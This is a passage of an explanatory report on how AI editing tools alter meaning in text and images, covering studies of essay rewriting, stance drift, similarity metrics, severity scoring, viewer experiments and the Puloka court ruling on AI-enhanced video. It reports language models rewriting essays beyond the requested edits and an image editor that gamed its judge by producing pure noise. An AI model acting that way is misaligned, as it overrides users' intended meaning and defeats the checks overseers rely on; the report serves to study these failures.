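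These figures show that the models changed much more than the user asked them to, but they are weaker evidence that the meaning changed. If a model removes half of the "I"s and "my"s from an essay, the embedding will probably move even if the argument stays the same. The embeddings could have moved in a shared direction just because the essays all became more formal. Abdulhai and colleagues got similar results with other embedding models, but those also respond to style. They could test this by having a person make some of the essays formal without changing any claim, then measuring how far the embeddings move.

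The expert's feedback on the drafts can't explain all of the rewriting, since the models changed the emotional language even more without that feedback.

While correcting one student's grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the student's comparison of costs and benefits. It also added the condition that America isn't ready for these vehicles until it can introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The student doubted whether the country should have the cars, but the new ending implies that it eventually should.

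In another example, GPT-5 mini had permission to make general improvements to a student's essay. The student supported self-driving cars but listed several objections, including lost profits in other industries and situations that the cars couldn't handle. The model reduced these objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and concluded that deploying it was "the responsible course". It also changed the death of a woman "at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to a "fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber", which no longer makes clear that the car killed her. The essay still supported self-driving cars, so checking only its stance would have missed these changes.

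A third student joked that the technology might sound like something from Back to the Future. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the film reference and wrote that the cars' spread "presents a complex dual potential". Expanding an essay can involve adding material, but it doesn't require removing a joke.

The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show how common it is. The most useful addition would be to have human readers count how many of the grammar-only edits changed an essay's conclusion. All three models are also well behind current ones.

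### Writing a position and reading it back

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a position stays the same when AI both writes a message and reads it. A model receives a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". It writes an argument of up to 100 words from that position. The same model, without any record of the first step, then reads the argument and chooses the position it expresses. This does not test editing, because there is no original text.

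The stance preservation rate is the average probability of getting the starting position back. If Tᵢᵢ is the probability that position i comes back as position i, the rate for one proposition is:

SPR = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5

Liu and colleagues averaged this over 112 propositions, with 100 trials for each starting position. Random guessing would score 0.2. In the table, "more extreme" means that "agree" came back as "agree strongly" or "disagree" as "disagree strongly", and "reversed" means that the message changed sides. The last column, summed from the published figures, shows how often the result was still correctly for, against or neutral.

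| Model | Preservation rate | More extreme | Reversed | Still for, against or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
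| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.4's rate of 0.59 is low mainly because it recovered plain "agree" and "disagree" correctly only about 14% of the time. It nearly always recovered the two extreme positions. People also find it hard to tell "agree" from "agree strongly" in a short argument, but that can't fully explain the errors, because all nine models made positions more extreme more often than they made them milder. For someone who only needs to know which side a message is on, GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time.

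Most fixes made little difference. Giving examples to GPT-4o mini, shuffling the answer options or asking it to check its work changed its score by at most 0.02. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.775 when it had to check its work as an impartial reviewer and used more reasoning, so it can do better than its default score.

In a small check of where the errors arise, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". GPT-5.4 had been told to argue for "agree" in 20 of them, but the majority of readers classified all 20 as "disagree", so the model had already reversed the position while writing. When the assigned position was "disagree", the readers identified it correctly, and the error arose when GPT-5.4 classified its own argument as "disagree strongly". An editing tool only writes, and it has an original to follow, so these rates can't be used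 to estimate how often an edit changes a stance. The check also covered only one proposition, and a language model may treat a proposal to abandon AI differently from other proposals.

### Repeated rewriting

People often run a text through an AI tool several times, so small changes can build up. Belem and colleagues tested this by having each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, producing five versions, and comparing each with the original sentence.

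For scientific findings, the rates changed mostly in the first paraphrase and then levelled off, but the share of radiology sentences that had become more certain kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that share went from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five, while the share that had become less certain hardly changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, so a model had more of them left to weaken each time.

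If each paraphrase independently raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences that were still unchanged, and none ever returned to its original level, about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would be more certain after five rounds. The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are easier to distort than others, or that later paraphrases sometimes undo earlier changes.

The experiment used single sentences and repeated the same instruction. Someone revising a long report might ask for a shorter version, then a friendlier one, then a summary for the front page. Each request could cause the tool to drop a hedge in a different way, but the rest of the document may also help it recover the intended meaning, so the results don't show how quickly a long document would change. Comparing each new version with the first draft, as Belem and colleagues did, is still a sensible precaution, because several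 edits that each look harmless can together change the meaning.

### From edited posts to public opinion

Small changes could also build up across many people. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured changes to individual posts, then simulated how such changes might affect a social network. The two results deserve very different levels of confidence.

The nine models edited up to 200 posts from each side of a topic to improve them. Eight have downloadable weights, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A set of five classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of typical posts on each side. The shift is the score after editing minus the score before.

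Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of every topic except atheism, and most of the other models showed similar patterns. The main analysis left out rewrites that changed sides, on the assumption that a user would notice and reject them, but including them gave similar results. A model's shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions it expressed when asked directly. Atheism was again an exception, since the models spoke positively about it but edited posts against it.

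These classifiers also rely on embeddings, so tone could explain part of the shift. Polishing tends to make prose warmer, and warm prose may resemble supportive posts on most topics. Tone might also explain the exception, if many of the posts against atheism were warm religious messages. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that giving the models an ideological viewpoint moved the scores in the expected direction, so the classifiers do detect opinion. Asking readers to compare some of the posts before and after editing could show how much of the shift people notice.

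The simulation starts from a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person i begins with an opinion xᵢ(0), and at every step combines it with what other people appear to think:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here λᵢ is how stubborn person i is, Wᵢⱼ is how much person j influences them, and f is the change the AI tool makes to an opinion before others see it. Because people respond to edited opinions and then post edited versions of their own, the tool's bias enters again at every step.

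In a simplified case, everyone uses the tool and is equally stubborn, influence is balanced across the network, and each edit moves an opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed point. The final shift in average opinion is then the effect of a single round of edits multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

If each edit moves opinions a tenth of the way (m = 0.9) and λ is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9. If people are less stubborn (λ = 0.1), it rises to about 4.7. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which is independent of the tool.

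Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma 3 12B. When 60% of users used the tool on every post about abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of edits. The network and the editing shifts came from data, but the researchers assigned the users' opinions and stubbornness, and 8.9 was the highest result among the combinations they tried.

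Nobody has observed a shift like this on a real platform. LinkedIn, the paper's main example of a platform that offered to improve users' posts, has since discontinued the feature. The assumption that users would accept the tool's wording is fairly realistic, since the British adults who received AI-written paragraphs about their own views seldom changed them. It is much less likely that 60% of a network's users would use the same model for every post on a topic.

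## Scoring meaning preservation in images

The size of a change is an even poorer guide to its meaning in pictures than in text, because a single pixel, unlike most words, means nothing on its own. Suppose a news photograph of a million pixels shows a man at a shop counter holding a pistol. The pistol covers 2,000 pixels, so replacing it with the fabric of the man's coat changes only 0.2% of the picture, while brightening the photo changes every pixel but leaves the meaning intact.

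Generative editors widen this gap because they redraw the whole picture. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took pictures edited by Google's Nano-Banana and restored the original content wherever the edit was visible, so that to a viewer the edit was undone. A detector trained on Nano-Banana's output still rated these pictures as more likely to be edited than untouched photos in 82% of comparisons. When they instead pasted only the edited patch into an untouched photo, the figure was 72%. So the detector was responding more to faint traces across the picture than to the change a viewer would care about.

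### Comparing pixels and patches

The simplest scores compare each pixel with the one in the same position in the other picture. The mean squared error (MSE) squares the differences and averages them. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the result on a logarithmic scale, where a higher number means a closer match:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the highest value a pixel can have. If brightening adds 10 to every pixel, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1. If erasing the pistol changes each of its pixels by 100, the MSE is 0.002 × 100² = 20 and the PSNR is 35.1. By this score, the picture without the pistol is more faithful than the brightened one.

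Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For matching patches a and b, μ is the average brightness, σ is the standard deviation, σₐᵦ measures how far the two patches vary together, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero:

SSIM = [(2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)]

Brightening a patch evenly doesn't affect its pattern of light and dark, so only the terms with μ change. A mid-grey patch that goes from 120 to 130 scores 0.997, which is sensible. But the score for a picture is the average over all its patches. If the patches that touch the pistol make up 0.3% of the picture and all score 0, the picture without the pistol also gets 0.997.

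Pixel differences are better at predicting whether people will notice an edit. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017) averaged the colour difference between the original and manipulated versions of 30 photos, and people spotted the manipulation more often when the difference was larger. A small difference should therefore not reassure a tester, because viewers will probably miss a small edit that does change the meaning.

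### Comparing learned features

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) criticised PSNR and SSIM as "simple, shallow functions" that miss much of how people see. Their alternative, LPIPS, runs two pictures through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses at several stages. They weighted the responses to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS suits questions about appearance, such as whether compression has visibly damaged a photo. However, it can miss a small edit that changes the meaning, such as removing a dark pistol held against a dark coat, because the two pictures look much alike and LPIPS averages over the whole picture.

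A tester can avoid the averaging by recording where each difference occurs. Nguyen and colleagues combined colour differences, SSIM and LPIPS into a map of where each edit had changed the photo. When reviewers checked 200 maps, they judged the map usable in 84.5% of their ratings, but in only 69% for edits to particular objects, people or text. Such a map helps a person find the changes but doesn't show whether they matter.

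Testers also compare embeddings of whole pictures by cosine similarity, as they do for text. CLIP, a widely used model, learned by matching pictures with their captions, so its similarity score tends to reflect the kind of thing a caption mentions. DINO learned from pictures alone, partly by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture, and is usually more sensitive to how a particular object looks. CLIP has a fair chance of detecting the missing pistol, since a caption would probably mention the pistol. It is less likely to detect that a crowd of forty has lost three people or that a road sign shows a new speed limit. As with text embeddings, each model needs its own cut-off.

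### Comparing faces

In portraits, people worry most about identity preservation, or how recognisably an edited picture still shows the same person. Testers usually measure it with a face-recognition model such as ArcFace, which turns each face into an embedding. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) average the embeddings of several photos of a person, so that one odd expression or camera angle has less influence. They measure the cosine similarity between this average and the embedding of the face in the edited picture.

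Over four edits in a row, the average face similarity for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 fell from about 0.71 to 0.53. Whether the face still counts as the same person's depends on the cut-off. At 0.6, a face with the starting average would pass and one with the final average would fail, but at 0.5 both would pass. Ren and colleagues sensibly report the share of matches at many cut-offs instead of choosing one. They work for Phota Labs, which sells a tool for preserving identity, so its wins over rival products in their benchmark need independent confirmation.

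They also acknowledge that a close match between embeddings may not look like a good likeness. A stranger can compare two photos but may not know what makes a face recognisable to the person's friends. They therefore had only the people pictured, or others who knew them, compare about 1,000 pairs. That is a good idea, but the raters chose the picture they preferred overall, including its quality and how well it followed the instruction, so their votes don't measure likeness alone.

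Even a perfect identity score would cover only part of what viewers learn from a portrait. When the White House altered a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong to make her appear to cry, the picture still showed her. A good face-recognition model would probably have matched the two versions, because developers train these models to recognise people whatever their expression. For a similar reason, an edit that lightened someone's skin could also get a high identity score.

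### Judges that list the differences

A vision-language judge can describe what changed instead of reducing it to a number. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, give the judge the original, the edited picture and the instruction. Their audit prompt has three steps:

1. Work out what the instruction asks to change, what the result should be and what should stay the same.
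2. Compare the pictures, note every visible difference and decide whether the instruction covers it.
3. Write two lists, one of requested changes that are missing, incomplete or wrong, and one of visible changes that the instruction doesn't cover.

Each entry must describe a single change that someone else could check by looking. The prompt forbids speculation and numerical scores. Suppose a user asks an editor to brighten the shop photo, and the editor does so but also erases the pistol. The first list should then be empty, and the second should contain something like "the pistol in the man's hand is gone".

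Chen and colleagues didn't ask the judge for a score because such scores are noisy and the same number can mean different things for different pictures. Their other reason was that a single score doesn't show whether the editor ignored the request or damaged the rest of the picture.

Counting the entries in the raw lists doesn't work well either, because a judge may describe one change twice or split it into several. Chen and colleagues therefore produce 16 edits of the same picture and have a language model merge all the lists into one checklist, dropping any "unintended" change that the user had requested. The judge then looks at each edit again and answers yes or no for every item. The whole process takes about a second per picture. Two people checked 565 checklist items and agreed that 553 had visual support. They agreed that the checklist had no evident omissions in 58 of 60 groups.

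The judge failed badly in one experiment, though. Chen and colleagues use the two counts as rewards for training an image editor. When they rewarded the editor only for avoiding unintended changes, it learned to produce pure visual noise. The count of unintended changes fell to almost zero, when it should have been very high because noise preserves nothing of the original. With both rewards, the editor improved, and its average pixel change outside the target area fell by 8.4%. Anyone who uses such a judge should keep both lists and include a few obviously ruined pictures among the test cases.

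A count also gives every change the same weight, so a wheel rim that turns silver adds as much to the total as a pistol that vanishes.

### A retouching score fitted to human ratings

One way to weight changes is to collect people's ratings and fit a formula to them. *A Perceptual Metric for Photo Retouching* (Kee and Farid, 2011) did this for pictures of people, scoring each retouched photo from 1 to 5 by how much it differed from the original. Several countries were then considering laws on labelling retouched photos, because of research linking idealised bodies in the media to eating disorders. According to Scientific American's *Computer Model Spots Image Fraud*, Farid objected that a simple label would treat a cropped picture like a reshaped body. The rating was meant to be published next to the picture, so that readers could tell light retouching from heavy and publishers had a reason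 to retouch less.

In their patent on the method, Farid and Kee (2015), in *Perceptual Rating of Digital Image Retouching*, describe eight measurements:

- Four concern shape. A program estimates how far each part of the person has moved between the two pictures, then takes the average and standard deviation for the face and for the body. Movement at the bust, waist and thighs counts double.
- Two are the average and standard deviation of SSIM over the face, leaving out the brightness terms.
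- Two measure how much the retoucher blurred or sharpened the face, for example to smooth the skin.

To turn these measurements into a rating, Kee and Farid collected 468 pairs of pictures, mainly from the websites of professional retouchers. They recruited 390 people online, and each rated how different the person looked in 70 pairs, which gave about 50 ratings per pair. They then trained a regression model to predict the average rating from the eight measurements, and tested it on each pair in turn after training it on the other 467.

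The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings, and 81% were within half a point of them. The correlation was 0.52 for SSIM alone and only 0.30 for mean squared error, mostly because neither measures large changes of shape. One of the model's largest errors was to overrate the removal of a boy's blemishes, which changed a lot of skin but hardly changed how he looked to the raters. Others were to underrate make-up on a woman and new teeth for a man, which were small changes by its measurements but altered their appearance a great deal.

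This is still a good model for building a score, because people's judgements determined how much each measurement counted. But the raters judged only how different the person looked. That suits a warning about body image but not a news photo, because two pictures of the same man can look almost identical and support opposite conclusions about whether he was armed.

### Scoring the consequences

Singh, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *T-IMPACT*, try to score how much an edit changes the story that a news picture and its caption appear to tell. In one of their examples, giving a construction worker glasses has low severity, changing the worker's face has medium severity, and removing the worker has high severity. The raw score combines five components:

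S = 0.35T + 0.25I + 0.20C + 0.15L + 0.05(1 − V)

T is the importance of the object's type; I is how badly the edit clashes with its context; C is contradiction (for instance, between picture and caption); L is how much the edited area stands out; and V is its visibility. The table applies the formula to the shop photo with the caption "Armed man threatens shop staff". The component values are invented.

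| Component | Weight | Pistol erased | Picture brightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the object (T) | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clash with context (I) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Contradiction (C) | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Salience (L) | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Lack of visibility (1 − V) | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Raw score | | 0.70 | 0.06 |

The formula ranks the two edits correctly here, but only because whoever made up the values already knew the correct ranking. When software estimates the values, the ranking is close to random. Singh and colleagues had three people rate the severity of 500 manipulated posts, and the raw score's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.025. Adjusting the scores to fit human ratings raised it to 0.115. By comparison, one rater's correlation with the average of the other two was 0.428.

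The adjustment behind the improvement to 0.115 can merge neighbouring scores into ties, but it can't move a post above one that had a higher raw score. The improvement therefore doesn't mean the formula is better at ranking two edits by how much they matter.

Kee and Farid's 0.80 isn't directly comparable, because they asked an easier question and averaged about 50 ratings per picture, which removes most individual disagreement. They also fitted their model's weights to the ratings, whereas Singh and colleagues chose theirs by judgement, so fitting the T-IMPACT weights to many more ratings might help. Fitting can't remove the disagreement between raters, some of which may come from imagining different audiences. A rater who imagines a reader scrolling past the post will rate it differently from one who imagines a jury.

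In *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, Tan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that where an edit falls matters more than how much it changes. To find the places that matter, they divide a picture's main subject into three to five regions, cover one region at a time and have a model caption each result. A language model then compares each caption with the caption of the full picture. A region is most important if covering it changes what the subject appears to be, and next most important if it changes the subject's state, attributes or actions. In the shop photo, covering the hand might turn "an armed man" into "a man", while covering a shoulder would probably change nothing.

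Only 4,899 of the 23,632 picture pairs in Tan and colleagues' collection come from this procedure. For the rest, they mostly selected or created edits to visually prominent objects, and prominence is a much rougher guide to meaning. Looking only at the main subject would have missed the edit that led AP to stop working with Narciso Contreras, because the video camera he removed was in the corner of the frame. But the captioning method is easy to reuse. A tester who has both versions of an image can caption each one, and a difference between the captions is a good reason to examine the edit.

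Nguyen and colleagues measure severity on a scale with plain descriptions instead of a formula. They define severity as the harm an edited picture could do if people believed it was real. The shares below cover about 106,000 edits to objects, people, text and backgrounds. Two AI models assigned the levels.

| Severity | If people believed the picture | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They would get nothing important wrong, as when one dessert replaces another | 59% |
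| 1 | They might rely on a mildly false impression | 27% |
| 2 | They could be wrong about people, products, places or events, as when a warning sign disappears | 11% |
| 3 | Someone could suffer real harm, for example from fake evidence of an accident | 2.6% |

Two people reviewed 200 edits and agreed on severity in 75.5% of cases. The concrete descriptions probably helped, and a newsroom or hospital could write its own examples for each level. Nguyen and colleagues also hid the editing instructions from the two AI models, because their polite wording had made every edit seem less harmful.

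Nguyen and colleagues point out that an editor can remove a warning sign exactly as the user asked and still produce a picture with moderate severity, because someone who sees it may think that a dangerous place is safe. Chen and colleagues' judge would correctly return two empty lists for the same edit, so a tester who cares about the audience as well as the user needs both kinds of check.

### Asking the viewers

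All these scores are attempts to predict what viewers will see or believe. A tester can measure belief directly by showing the original to some people and the edited version to others, then asking both groups the same questions. For a given claim, the effect of the edit is:

Effect = share who believe the claim after seeing the edit − share who believe it after seeing the original

If 85% of people who see the original shop photo say the man was armed, but only 10% of those who see the edited one do, the edit's effect is −75 percentage points. For the brightened picture, the effect should be close to zero. Viewers should be randomly assigned to a version, and nobody should see both before answering, since comparing them would reveal the edit. This experiment would also be the best evidence for a court deciding whether an edit gives people a "fundamentally different understanding" of a picture.

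*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) has a design worth copying. In the study, 200 Americans looked through 24 photos for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each person then saw one of four second sets, chosen at random: the same photos, a set with AI edits, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited set. The edited sets changed 12 of the 24 pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression.

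Everyone then answered a question about each original photo, such as whether the bride had been smiling. The questionnaire showed the photo with the relevant detail covered, so people knew which picture the question was about without seeing the answer. Some questions were about things the edits had added and others were about things they had removed, so a habit of saying yes couldn't produce the result by itself. The table shows how often people answered wrongly about the 12 pictures. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

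| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 2.3 | 19% |
| Videos of the originals | 2.8 | 24% |
| Edited photos | 3.8 | 31% |
| Videos of the edited photos | 4.6 | 39% |

The group that saw only original photos is an essential baseline. Its members got 19% of the answers wrong, so the edited photos account for about 12 of the 31 percentage points, or one and a half extra false memories per person. Compared with this group, people who saw the edited photos were about 10% more confident in their false memories, and those who saw videos of the edited photos were 19% more confident.

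The researchers chose edits that changed the content of the pictures, so 31% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary phone enhancement misleads people. The experiment also can't show whether the label helped, because the researchers labelled the second set as enhanced for all four groups.

A test of news photos should follow the design used by Pataranutaporn and colleagues but skip the first viewing of the originals. They included that step because they were studying memory. Newspaper readers usually see only the published version and have no memory of the original to compare it with, so an edit could affect their beliefs much more. The tester should ask people what was happening when the picture was taken, starting with an open question, because specific questions reveal only the false beliefs that the tester thought to ask about.

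The number of people needed depends on how many pictures the test covers. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups on a single yes-or-no question can reach 20 percentage points. Pataranutaporn and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by combining answers about 12 pictures. An editor testing one photo would need around 400 people per group to bring the margin down to 7 points.

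## Image enhancement that adds or changes content

Someone who presses "enhance" on a blurred photo usually hopes to see more of what the camera recorded. Brightening a face in deep shadow may make it recognisable, because the camera recorded small differences between the dark pixels. But if a detail isn't in the file, a tool can only leave it out or make it up.

### Why upscaling has to guess

Upscaling gives a picture more pixels, and the easiest way to see why this involves guessing is to start with the reverse. Shrinking a picture to half its width and height replaces each block of four pixels with a single pixel of their average brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Very different blocks can end up the same:

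| Block | Top row | Bottom row | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark stripe on the left | 20, 180 | 20, 180 | 100 |
| Dark stripe on the right | 180, 20 | 180, 20 | 100 |
| Plain grey | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100 |

The small picture contains only the number 100. There are 8,752,741 blocks of four whole numbers that average exactly 100, and the pixel itself doesn't show which one it came from. Blur causes the same problem, because light from neighbouring points mixes before the sensor records it.

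The surrounding pixels narrow the choice. A block in the middle of a clear sky was probably plain grey, but one on a striped shirt probably had a stripe. An AI upscaler learns these regularities from many sharp pictures and their shrunken versions. Given a new small picture, it returns sharp blocks that are likely in those surroundings.

Suppose the surroundings make the two striped blocks equally likely. A tool could return plain grey, midway between them, which is wrong by 80 at every pixel and so always has a squared error of 6,400. A tool that returns one of the striped blocks is exactly right half the time and wrong by 160 at every pixel the other half, so its squared error averages 12,800, twice as much. Most customers would still prefer the striped version, because it looks like a real shirt and the grey one looks like a blur.

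*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's article for defence lawyers, describes a more general result, a 2024 proof that the smallest achievable uncertainty grows as restored pictures look more realistic. Perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. This is the same factor as in the shirt example, although the proof doesn't use squared error. The limit applies to the best possible tool, so developers can still make a mediocre upscaler both more realistic and more accurate.

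The guessing is unusually easy to see in PULSE, a face upscaler that researchers at Duke University released in 2020. It used a model that generates portraits of people who don't exist, and searched those portraits for one that would match the blurred input when shrunk. It could turn a 16 by 16 pixel face into a 1,024 by 1,024 one, which is 4,096 new pixels for each old one. When someone gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

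PULSE worked as designed when it turned a low-resolution photo of Obama into a white man's face, because that face shrank to roughly the same pixels as Obama's. The portrait generator produced white faces more readily than Black ones, so the search tended to find a white face first. Because a completely wrong face can shrink to match the input, nobody can check an upscaler by shrinking its output and comparing the two.

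Phone cameras can add detail before the user opens any editing tool. In 2023, a Reddit user shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, put it on a screen and photographed it from across a dark room with a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra. The phone's photo showed surface detail that the picture on the screen didn't have. Samsung explained that its software recognises the moon and uses a trained model to enhance the detail.

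The test was clever because the user knew exactly which details were missing. The added details may well have been right, since the same side of the moon always faces the earth. But they came from other pictures of the moon, so a photo enhanced this way wouldn't help someone looking for a new crater.

### Enhancement by fixed rules

Older methods use a formula instead of a trained model. Nearest-neighbour upscaling copies each pixel, so one pixel with a value of 100 becomes four pixels of 100 when the image's width and height are doubled. Bilinear upscaling blends neighbouring pixels, so the point halfway between a 100 and a 140 becomes 120. The results look blocky or soft, so viewers can at least see that detail is missing.

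A common formula for sharpening exaggerates how far each pixel differs from its surroundings:

new value = old value + k × (old value − local average)

If k is 1 and the local average is 110, a pixel of 120 becomes 130 and a pixel of 100 becomes 90. The difference between them has doubled, so the edge stands out more. A pixel that equals its local average doesn't change, so the formula can't add an eyelash to a smooth patch of skin. If k is too high, the formula can produce bright halos along edges.

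A simple denoising rule replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If five neighbouring pixels are 98, 100, 180, 101 and 103, the 180 becomes 101. This improves the image if the 180 was a speck of noise, but if it was a distant headlight, the filter has removed a car from the image.

Fixed rules can change content too, but another analyst can apply the same rule with the same settings, get the same picture and explain what kinds of mistakes the rule makes. Resch points out that a generative tool can give different results when run twice on the same video. Developers can often prevent this by fixing the tool's random starting point, but the repeatable result is still a guess.

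Some of the detail that enhancement adds is real. If a video contains twenty frames of the same number plate, each shifted slightly because the camera moved, combining them can recover detail that no single frame contains. Many phones merge several exposures for a similar reason. A lawyer who sees a sharper picture therefore has to ask whether the added detail came from other frames of the same scene or from pictures of something else.

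### State v. Puloka

In March 2024, a court in Washington State had to decide what to do with such a picture. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting at a sports bar in Des Moines, near Seattle. A bystander had recorded about ten seconds of it on an iPhone. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence said the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation and then shooting in self-defence.

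The original was blurred and blocky, so the defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and film-maker, to make it clearer. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that Racherbaeumer enhanced seven videos with at least one AI tool. He mainly used Topaz Video AI, which enlarges and sharpens footage, and then processed the result in Adobe Premiere Pro.

Racherbaeumer acknowledged that he had no forensic training. The program had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges, but he didn't know what videos its developers had trained it on, whether it used generative AI, or whether forensic video analysts used it. Topaz Labs recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

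The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half the time for the defence. He said the program had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, so around 15 of every 16 pixels in the enhanced video had no counterpart in the original.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, although Resch recommends asking about it in cross-examination. Nearest-neighbour upscaling, which Fredericks endorsed, would add just as many pixels if it enlarged the video by the same amount, but it would fill them with copies of existing pixels.

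Fredericks's other objections were stronger. Objects in the enhanced video had not kept their original shapes and colours, and in a ten-second video of a shooting, a small change in the shape of a hand could matter a great deal. The program had removed information as well as adding it. It had made it impossible to tell which frames the phone had stored whole and which it had stored as changes from other frames. Analysts use that information to distinguish real movement from the effects of compression.

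The judge excluded the enhanced video on three grounds:

- Washington courts apply the Frye test, which admits a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The defence hadn't shown that forensic video analysts accepted this one.
- Expert evidence has to be reliable and helpful, and the method was too opaque and untested to qualify.
- The video "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and the risk of confusing or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed any value it had.

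The choice of community largely decided the first point, because film-makers routinely use programs like this. The judge was right not to choose film-makers, since they succeed if the audience likes the picture, but a jury needs to know whether Puloka's arm was really where the picture puts it. *Digital Parallel Construction*, in Criminal Legal News, quotes the order as finding that the program had "created false image detail".

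Still, general acceptance is only a proxy for accuracy. A more direct test would have been to film a staged fight with a good camera, reduce the footage to the quality of the bystander's video, enhance it and count the errors. According to Resch, the defence offered no such testing. Without it, neither the judge nor the film-maker who used the program could know how often it was wrong.

The jury watched the original video instead, and the defence's other expert could still base testimony on it. In May 2024 the jury convicted Puloka, who was sentenced to life without parole. Nobody can tell whether the enhanced video would have changed the verdict.

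### Later rulings and proposed rules

Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* described the question of whether to admit such video as apparently new to the courts. By December 2025 no appeals court had reversed the Washington ruling, and Resch knew of no published American decision that approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence. But a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so they could decide differently.

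Resch also suggests a second way to challenge enhanced video. Under the federal rules, a duplicate is usually as admissible as the original, provided it "accurately reproduces the original". A brightened copy can meet that standard, but a generatively enhanced one arguably can't, because it replaces what the camera recorded. The party offering it would then have to defend it as expert evidence or as an illustration. This matters in practice because prosecutors who have already produced the original file might otherwise present the enhanced version as just a copy.

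A proposed federal rule on AI evidence, Rule 707, has stalled. It would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the version that the committee redrafted in May. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it helps the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

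Furman's committee decided to study the draft rule further instead of recommending it. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it agreed in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether such a rule is necessary. Even if it is, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule would not take effect for more than three years.

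Rule 707 wouldn't have affected Puloka's trial, because Washington has its own rules of evidence and the defence called a witness as an expert. The rule is aimed at cases such as a police officer who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. An officer who pressed "enhance" on a security video would be in much the same position. Whether the rule covered that video would depend on whether a judge saw it as a kind of expert opinion about the scene or just as a clearer picture.

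The draft's definition of AI could also cover more than the committee wants. It includes any machine-based system that makes predictions "influencing real or virtual environments". If that covers an upscaler, it may also cover the software that merges exposures and reduces noise in an ordinary phone. A court could then find that the bystander's untouched video was partly a product of AI.

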